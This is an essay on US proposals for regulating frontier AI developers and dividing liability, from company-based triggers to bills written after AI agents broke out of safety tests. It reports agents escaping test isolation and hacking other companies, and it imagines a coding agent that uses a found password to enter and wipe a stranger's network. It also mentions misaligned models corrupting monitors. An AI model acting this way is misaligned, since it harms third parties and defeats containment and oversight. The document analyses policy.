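OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would apply based on a dangerous capability, so it could cover a narrow hacking model as well as a general one. Whether it covered the break-ins would depend on whether liability began during testing or only at release.

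## Duties attached to the company instead of the model or the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticised use-based rules for binding too many businesses, propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI. A developer that spent enough on general AI research would have preventive duties, regardless of how much any one of its models cost to train or how customers used it. The proposal doesn't cover narrow systems such as face recognition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules about models and uses will still be needed.

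### Why the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue against model triggers by pointing out that training compute is hard to define. A developer might spend compute generating synthetic data, repeating part of a run that crashed, or trying a method that failed, and they ask which of these should count. If a model keeps learning after release, every operation it performs could count as training. Lawmakers can answer such questions, but two states might answer them differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

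A legislature could instead use a dangerous property as the trigger, such as a tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this, like the threat of lawsuits, would give developers a reason not to look for that property. The law could require developers to look, but it would need another trigger to decide which developers must do so. This is their best argument against capability triggers, and it applies even if the legislature can measure capability well.

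Besides the cost to businesses, they reject use triggers for frontier risks because users can't detect or repair dangers that arise in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their alternative from finance and insurance. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself, and its duties often depend on its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their models and have to watch for new attacks. The comparison works well for a model the developer hosts, but an open-weight model is more like a drug, because the developer can do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

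Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, somebody must decide whether a fine-tuned version or an old model with new tools counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report on dangerous abilities in any of their systems at regular intervals, and whenever they make a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

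### Risks that belong to a firm

Some dangers come from how a company behaves, and a rule about its models would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A foreign government steals a poorly guarded *algorithmic secret*, an unpublished method for building better models, and uses it to train its own.
- An employee the company failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
- Managers quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things.
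- The company uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk depends on its trading strategy and staff as well as on the model.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In another of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Tests of each model alone might reveal nothing alarming, even though the agent could use the weaker model's information.

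A failure can also spread from one model to others. If a developer uses a misaligned model to train newer models or monitor the company's security, the fault could affect systems that passed their tests.

The break-ins during safety tests in 2026 support this part of the argument, because they depended partly on how companies had isolated the tests. But these examples justify duties about a company's conduct, which a law could impose regardless of what condition triggers them.

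### A billion dollars of research

The paper's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The total includes only research aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and solve problems in several domains. A carmaker could therefore spend $2 billion on self-driving software without being covered.

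Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this only as an illustration. Lawmakers could count spending on compute alone, or combine spending with a property of a model. As a possible intermediate step, they also suggest a law that covers every developer that has trained at least one model above $10^{26}$ operations but regulates the company's risky activities as a whole.

A spending threshold would probably need fewer updates than a compute threshold and be easier for legislators without technical training to follow, but it has definitional problems of its own. Suppose a developer pays $1.5 billion upfront for research chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts. After three years the accounts show only $900 million, which is below a threshold of $1 billion over three years. If the developer also uses the chips to serve customers, somebody has to decide what share of the cost counts as research.

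### How far American law has moved

California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 covered models based on their training compute and, in its final form, their training cost. The state's current law, SB 53, adds company size as a criterion. Any developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish basic information about new frontier models and report serious incidents. The fuller duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year.

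New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. The trigger in the version the legislature first passed in 2025 included more than $100 million in total spending on compute for frontier models. The amended version uses revenue, as California's law does. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. New York also placed its new AI office inside its financial regulator, which fits the comparison with banking.

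Illinois legislators considered two bills that would put duties on AI companies. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have combined rules for frontier developers with rules for large chatbot companies. It was still in committee in May, with no recorded votes, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The law requires large AI companies to adopt risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

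Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July with support from both parties. Ball has also written a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

| Measure | Trigger for the fuller duties | Main duties | Liability to victims | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $10^{26}$ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report on risks from internal use | Creates none; the state can seek penalties | In force |
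| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Nearly the same as California's | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | Creates none | Signed; starts in January 2027 |
| SB 3261, Illinois | $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue; for chatbots, 1 million monthly users and $25 million | Safety plan and yearly audit; no release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risk; child-safety plan for chatbots | Creates none | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
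| FRONTIER Act, federal | $10^{26}$ operations, then two levels of revenue and AI spending | Reports, audits and outside assessments that increase with size | Creates none; protects licensed assessors from most lawsuits | Not enacted |
| Ball's draft | $1 billion of frontier research in 36 months; separately, 25 million monthly US users | Safety framework for big spenders; published rules of model behaviour for widely used products | Lists factors for courts; creates no claim or defence | Private draft |

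All of the penalties in the table go to governments. They may deter a developer, but an injured person receives nothing from them.

### The three levels of the FRONTIER Act

The lowest level of the FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. The middle level applies if, over the past 36 months, the developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers at this level must register with the department, publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report on risks from internal use every three months.

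At least every six months, a licensed independent organisation must assess each developer at the top level, which covers those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. This assessment is much more demanding than the audit because the organisation has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. An auditor only has to determine whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak one.

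The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, and later ones could last 90 days and be renewed.

The federal bill's reporting rule, unlike California's, covers a loss of control over a model even if no one dies or is injured and no larger catastrophe results. A developer whose model was above the compute threshold would probably have to report agents that escaped a test and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

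In exchange, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This would probably displace most of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though those states could argue that their existing duties survive because they are not "new". States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and apply general law such as negligence.

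The bill has made little visible progress. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections but thinks a federal standard could still follow.

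### Size as an exemption

American legislators have adopted less of Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea than the revenue figures suggest. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a developer's size matters only if it has crossed the compute line. Smaller companies that cross the line are spared the heavier duties, but a company that hasn't crossed it is not covered, however large it is. Four hypothetical companies show the difference.

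| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lab: one run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, $1.5 billion a year on general AI research, no revenue | Covered | Lighter duties | Lowest level | Safety framework |
| Efficient developer: largest run $6 \times 10^{25}$, $3 billion a year on the same research, $2 billion in yearly revenue | Covered | Outside | Outside | Safety framework |
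| Chatbot company: largest run $10^{25}$, $100 million a year on research, 30 million US users including teenagers | Outside | Outside | Outside | Behaviour rules |
| Small firm: spends $2 million retraining an open-weight model on virus data | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A revenue trigger can miss a new lab whose investors fund very dangerous research before it sells anything, and such a lab may have fewer experienced safety staff than an established competitor. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of the danger it creates. Spending is the better trigger here, but a law that covers only companies meeting both thresholds, like the FRONTIER Act, loses much of that advantage.

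Keeping the compute threshold leaves a gap when developers train models efficiently. Even for a company the law covers, the main duties concern its frontier models, which these statutes define by compute. A developer could therefore be covered because of one enormous training run but owe no safety report on its most popular model, if that model took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this is a practical problem.

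The FRONTIER Act would make the problem harder to fix. The department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider more efficient training methods, but it could only raise the thresholds, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower the one for compute. SB 3261 handled this better by letting the state attorney general revise the definitions in either direction.

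### Counting users

Ball's threshold of 25 million monthly users, unlike his spending threshold, is meant to measure reach, so it could cover a company whose model is neither new nor especially capable. The developer would have to publish what its model is meant to do, which rules no customer or user can override, and how it protects minors. The duty would apply only if minors might foreseeably use the product. A developer of a language model made mainly for children would have this duty regardless of how many users it had.

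Reach is a sensible trigger for duties concerning flaws that a developer can repair once for everyone. But Ball's definition counts only people who log in to the developer's system or call it directly through software. A customer who chats with a shop's website may do neither, even though the developer's model writes the answers. A developer that sold only to other businesses could reach 100 million people and have almost no monthly users under the draft. Like the EU's count of registered users, Ball's definition would also miss many users of open-weight models.

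Illinois's SB 3261 set its chatbot threshold at 1 million users, low enough to include many companion apps. If a company earned $25 million a year and its app had 5 million users, the bill would cover the app even if it was designed for adults but popular with teenagers, while Ball's draft would not. The lower threshold makes more sense for harms to individual children, because a suicide encouraged by a chatbot is no less serious when the company is small.

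### Small firms with dangerous models

The small firm in the table is the hardest case for a company trigger. It spends $2 million, far below the $1 billion threshold, and benefits from training that someone else paid for. As training becomes more efficient, small firms may eventually be able to build such models from scratch.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they argue that society would still need to watch the largest developers because new dangers are likely to appear there first. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build, say, models that help make biological weapons, lawmakers could write a separate company-based rule for them. Beyond that, they admit they have no very good answer. They worry that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they recommend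 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

The reply is a good defence of regulating large developers, but it leaves the small firm unregulated. The opening findings of SB 3261 include the same concession, that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would help only a little. An order against a model would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an independent firm that had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

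### Harmless products and firms just below the line

Attaching duties to the company could also burden a large developer's harmless products. The hospital's scan reader would be no more dangerous if a frontier developer made it instead of a small manufacturer. Ball's draft sensibly lets the developer exclude models that can't pose a material catastrophic risk, as long as it explains why. The developer would then only have to write a short explanation instead of a full assessment.

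Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. Suppose the fuller duties cost $5 million a year, and a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. If its revenue grew from $499 million to $520 million, it would earn about $2 million more but spend $5 million on compliance. Its revenue would have to reach roughly $550 million before the growth increased its profit. This would matter to a few medium-sized companies, but hardly at all to developers with billions in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in a high threshold, because it spares start-ups and lets regulators with little technical expertise concentrate on a few firms.

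They also answer the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and with so few frontier developers, evasion would be obvious. The statutes still need careful wording. California's statute counts companies under direct or indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly, and creating one is the simplest way to divide a company.

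### Who pays for an injury

A company's size can't determine who should compensate a patient whom the triage assistant sends to the back of the queue. The developer may earn $5 billion a year, but we can't tell from its revenue whether the model was defective or the integrator misread the hospital's codes. Size matters to compensation mainly because a large company can pay, which may be a reason to let the victim collect from it first.

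Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise, since their proposal concerns prevention. In separate papers, they disagree about whether regulation should displace ordinary lawsuits or make use of them.

Ball's draft comes closest to addressing the question. Under it, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. The hospital and its integrator would probably have such control over the triage codes, while the developer of an open-weight model usually would not once others were running it. But the draft creates no presumption either way, so a court could consider both factors without changing its decision.

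The FRONTIER Act limits the liability of the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. If one of them approved inadequate safeguards and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the assessments, but it removes a reason to do them carefully, so the threat of losing a licence would have to provide that incentive instead.

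### A third principle or another proxy

As a trigger, research spending is mostly another proxy for generality and capability. The sample wording includes generality directly by counting only research aimed at models with a wide range of abilities. Spending is probably a better proxy than the compute used for one model, which may fall as training becomes cheaper. A leading developer tends to use the savings to train more or better models, so its total spending stays high.

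The proposal's new contribution is to require companies to guard algorithmic secrets, vet staff and control internal use. These duties concern the company's own conduct and don't follow from how general its model is or what customers use it for. But an untrustworthy employee could do as much damage at a ten-person laboratory that designs viruses as at a company with billions in revenue. The reason for the duties is therefore the danger of what a company holds, though its size is a practical way to choose who must comply first.

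## How American bills divide liability between developers and deployers

Fines under company-based laws go to governments, but other American bills deal with who should compensate victims. Congress had passed none of the federal ones by early December 2026, and none of them makes a developer more liable because its model is more general. Liability depends instead on how a company behaved, who was using the model or how much damage it did.

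### Product liability for any AI system

The most detailed of these bills is the Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and asks why AI should be any different.

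Under the bill, a claimant can win against a developer by proving any one of these:

- The developer designed the product carelessly.
- It carelessly gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
- The product didn't live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took every possible care.

A claimant who alleges careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill doesn't expressly require this for the strict liability claim, so victims' lawyers would probably prefer that claim. They would still have to persuade a court that a general model was defective, with no specification to compare it against.

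The bill's definition of AI includes almost any software that helps make a prediction or decision, even if it only applies a fixed formula. The income-averaging program behind Robodebt would probably count, and the scan reader would face the same tests as a frontier chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill covers only frontier models.

How general a model is could still affect a case indirectly. A product's "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody had trained its model to hack. General models are more likely to have skills and behaviours that their developers did not expect.

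How general a model is also affects when its deployer is liable. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it causes harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to its intended use. If the developer names no intended use, a court infers one from the developer's target market and how the product is distributed. Using a scan-reading model for almost anything else would be misuse, but hardly any ordinary business use of a general model would be, so more of the liability for general models would stay with the developer.

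A developer might respond by listing only a few safe uses in its terms. The bill voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, but a court might not treat a list of intended uses as such a term.

These rules do not cover deployers that are only careless. A hospital that used the triage assistant for triage but never tested it on its own records would have neither modified nor misused the assistant. An injured patient could probably still sue the hospital for negligence, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

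### When the developer cannot pay

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act would let the victim collect from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This is a good solution for a large company like Airbnb that chooses a Chinese model. But a small shop would have the same liability, and it may not know whose model its integrator used.

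Under the bill, if a solvent developer is already in court, the judge must dismiss from the case a deployer that did nothing to make itself liable. This saves the deployer the legal fees of a long trial.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet held anyone liable, but legislators don't have to wait for a verdict. Developers have a better complaint about timing, because they can't redesign products they have already sold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says it would apply to every lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm.

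Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released in March 2026, divides liability in almost the same way. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and a separate chatbot duty that the government would enforce as consumer protection law. Developers of advanced AI could be fined at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations. The draft therefore bases a preventive duty on advanced capability, while compensation depends mostly on defects and conduct. The law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, thought the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form.

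### Immunity when a professional uses the model

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make a developer's liability depend on how its model is used. Suppose a doctor asks a general model about a drug dose, gets a wrong answer and harms a patient. Under the bill, the developer could be immune from the patient's lawsuit. If the patient had asked the same model the same question at home, the developer would have no immunity.

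The developer receives immunity only if it meets the conditions listed in PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It must publish a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and a specification of how it designed the model to behave. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the ways the model can fail. It may redact trade secrets if it justifies doing so. NBC News reported that the immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

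According to Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill would preserve professionals' legal duty to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice. This makes sense when the professional knows something the developer doesn't, for instance from examining a patient.

Shifting liability from a model's developer to the doctor who uses it works badly for a flaw the doctor can't find, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions. The developer can't use a model card to warn of a flaw it hasn't looked for. A careful doctor might owe nothing, and the patient would then bear the loss. Even a negligent doctor might not have enough insurance to pay in full.

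PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) adds that the bill would replace differing state rules with one federal standard. Developers would welcome this, but few senators seem to support it. In April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

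Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if a frontier model caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

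A frontier model is one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train or cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill doesn't require it to be general. Its developer would not be liable for critical harm if it met all of these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

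The developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar law would count too, so a developer that already followed California's might get the immunity with almost no extra work.

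The bill lets the developer write its own protocol and publish only a high-level summary of it, and sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. It also requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". Read literally, this would let a developer stop following the protocol the day after release and still be immune, unless doing so amounted to recklessness.

Oddly, the threshold can make a developer harder to sue when more people die. If a careless developer's model helped somebody kill 99 people with a chemical weapon and injured nobody else, the families could sue for negligence. With a hundredth death, they would have to prove recklessness. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act imposes strict liability starting at a hundred deaths.

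Developers can reasonably argue that no company could insure against the largest disasters, and that immunity would encourage them to publish and follow safety plans. But SB 3444, unlike the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, does not make insurance money available to victims. It also gives deployers no immunity, so a business that used the model could be the only party victims can sue. The Illinois legislature enacted SB 315, which provides for yearly audits, but SB 3444 has not become law.

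### Bills that followed the break-ins

After AI models broke into real companies' systems during safety tests, legislators turned their attention to AI agents. On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only a plan to introduce it.

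The AI agent liability bill described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

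The "should have known" test weakens a developer's incentive to avoid looking for dangers, because a developer that never checked whether its agent could hack could still be liable. But the test is a low standard for a crime, and developers could fairly ask Congress to limit it to civil claims. Operators, by contrast, have an incentive to avoid learning about dangers, since a retailer that ignored every warning about its agent could say that it never knew what the agent would do.

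On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. A typical third party is the owner of a network that an agent breaks into, who has no contract and no say in how anyone uses the agent. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

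Senate negotiators have discussed a preventive duty instead. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), AI companies would have a duty of care, and the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty itself would not compensate anyone, but evidence that a company had failed to provide this proof could help a victim's lawsuit.

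There is also a dispute over how dangerous a model must be before the government can act. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that would allow government action against advanced models only for imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics replied that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

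### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing law would be more effective, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

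On 9 October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to a breach that Anthropic had disclosed by telling companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It also threatened unspecified consequences. The task force presented these demands as obligations, but their legal basis is unclear. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Ruben Gallego had complained that companies are not required to report rogue models.

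Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly supported the administration's view at the same hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could both be used to hold AI companies responsible.

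Ohm also identified a gap in criminal law. Hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, and legislators wrote that requirement with human hackers in mind. If an agent decides by itself to break into a network, its developer and operator may both truthfully say they did not intend it. Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. He also wanted strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI cyberattacks, according to LaCasse.

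Eastland reports that civil law has few precedents establishing who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Courts may eventually answer these questions, but the first major chatbot cases ended in settlements, which set no precedent. Relying on existing law therefore leaves early victims to pay for the lawsuits that would resolve them.

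### A retailer's agent damages a stranger's network

Suppose a retailer uses a coding agent, built on a general frontier model, to repair its inventory software. The agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter the network of a trucking company that has never dealt with the retailer. It deletes records there, and the trucking company loses $3 million. Nobody told the agent to do this, but the retailer had switched off a setting that made the agent ask permission before entering a new system.

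| Bill | Who would probably pay | What somebody must prove | Would a narrow tool be treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer | A defect, or carelessness in design or warnings, that caused the loss | Same tests, but the retailer could more easily be found to have misused it |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The developer, the retailer or both | For the developer, poor safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack; for the retailer, knowledge of what the agent would do | Only if its developer had no reason to expect that it could hack |
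| SB 3444 | Not decided by the bill, because the loss is too small | Whatever existing law requires | Not for a loss this small |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the haulage company could argue that a safer agent would always ask before entering a stranger's network. The developer would blame the retailer for switching off the approval setting. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and this developer had built in the option to switch the setting off. The court would probably dismiss the retailer from the case, even though leaving the setting on would have been the easiest way to prevent the loss. The haulage company could still try a negligence claim against the retailer under state law.

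The haulage company might not be able to sue under the AI LEAD Act. The bill defines a claimant to include companies, and its headings refer to harm to businesses. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A self-employed driver could sue for lost records, while a company with the same loss would have to persuade a court that Congress meant to include it. The omission looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

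Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the developer could hardly deny knowing that the agent could hack, because frontier developers test for this ability. The dispute would be about whether a switch that any customer could turn off was a reasonable safeguard. The retailer would probably be liable if an employee had read a warning that the agent broke into other systems without approval, but might not be if nobody had read it.

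SB 3444 would matter only if the damage were far greater. Suppose the agent spread through the haulage company's network to its customers and destroyed property worth $1.2 billion. If the same actions would be a crime when committed by a person, and the agent had acted without meaningful human intervention, the developer would be immune as long as it met the bill's conditions. The victims could still sue the retailer, but if it had $50 million in assets, it could pay only about 4% of their losses.

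SB 3444 would give the most protection to the companies best able to pay damages. A small company that sold a narrow hacking tool would not get the bill's immunity for the same disaster, because its model would fall below both the compute and cost thresholds. Its victims could sue it for ordinary negligence, while victims of a frontier model would have to prove that its developer was reckless or had failed to meet the bill's conditions.
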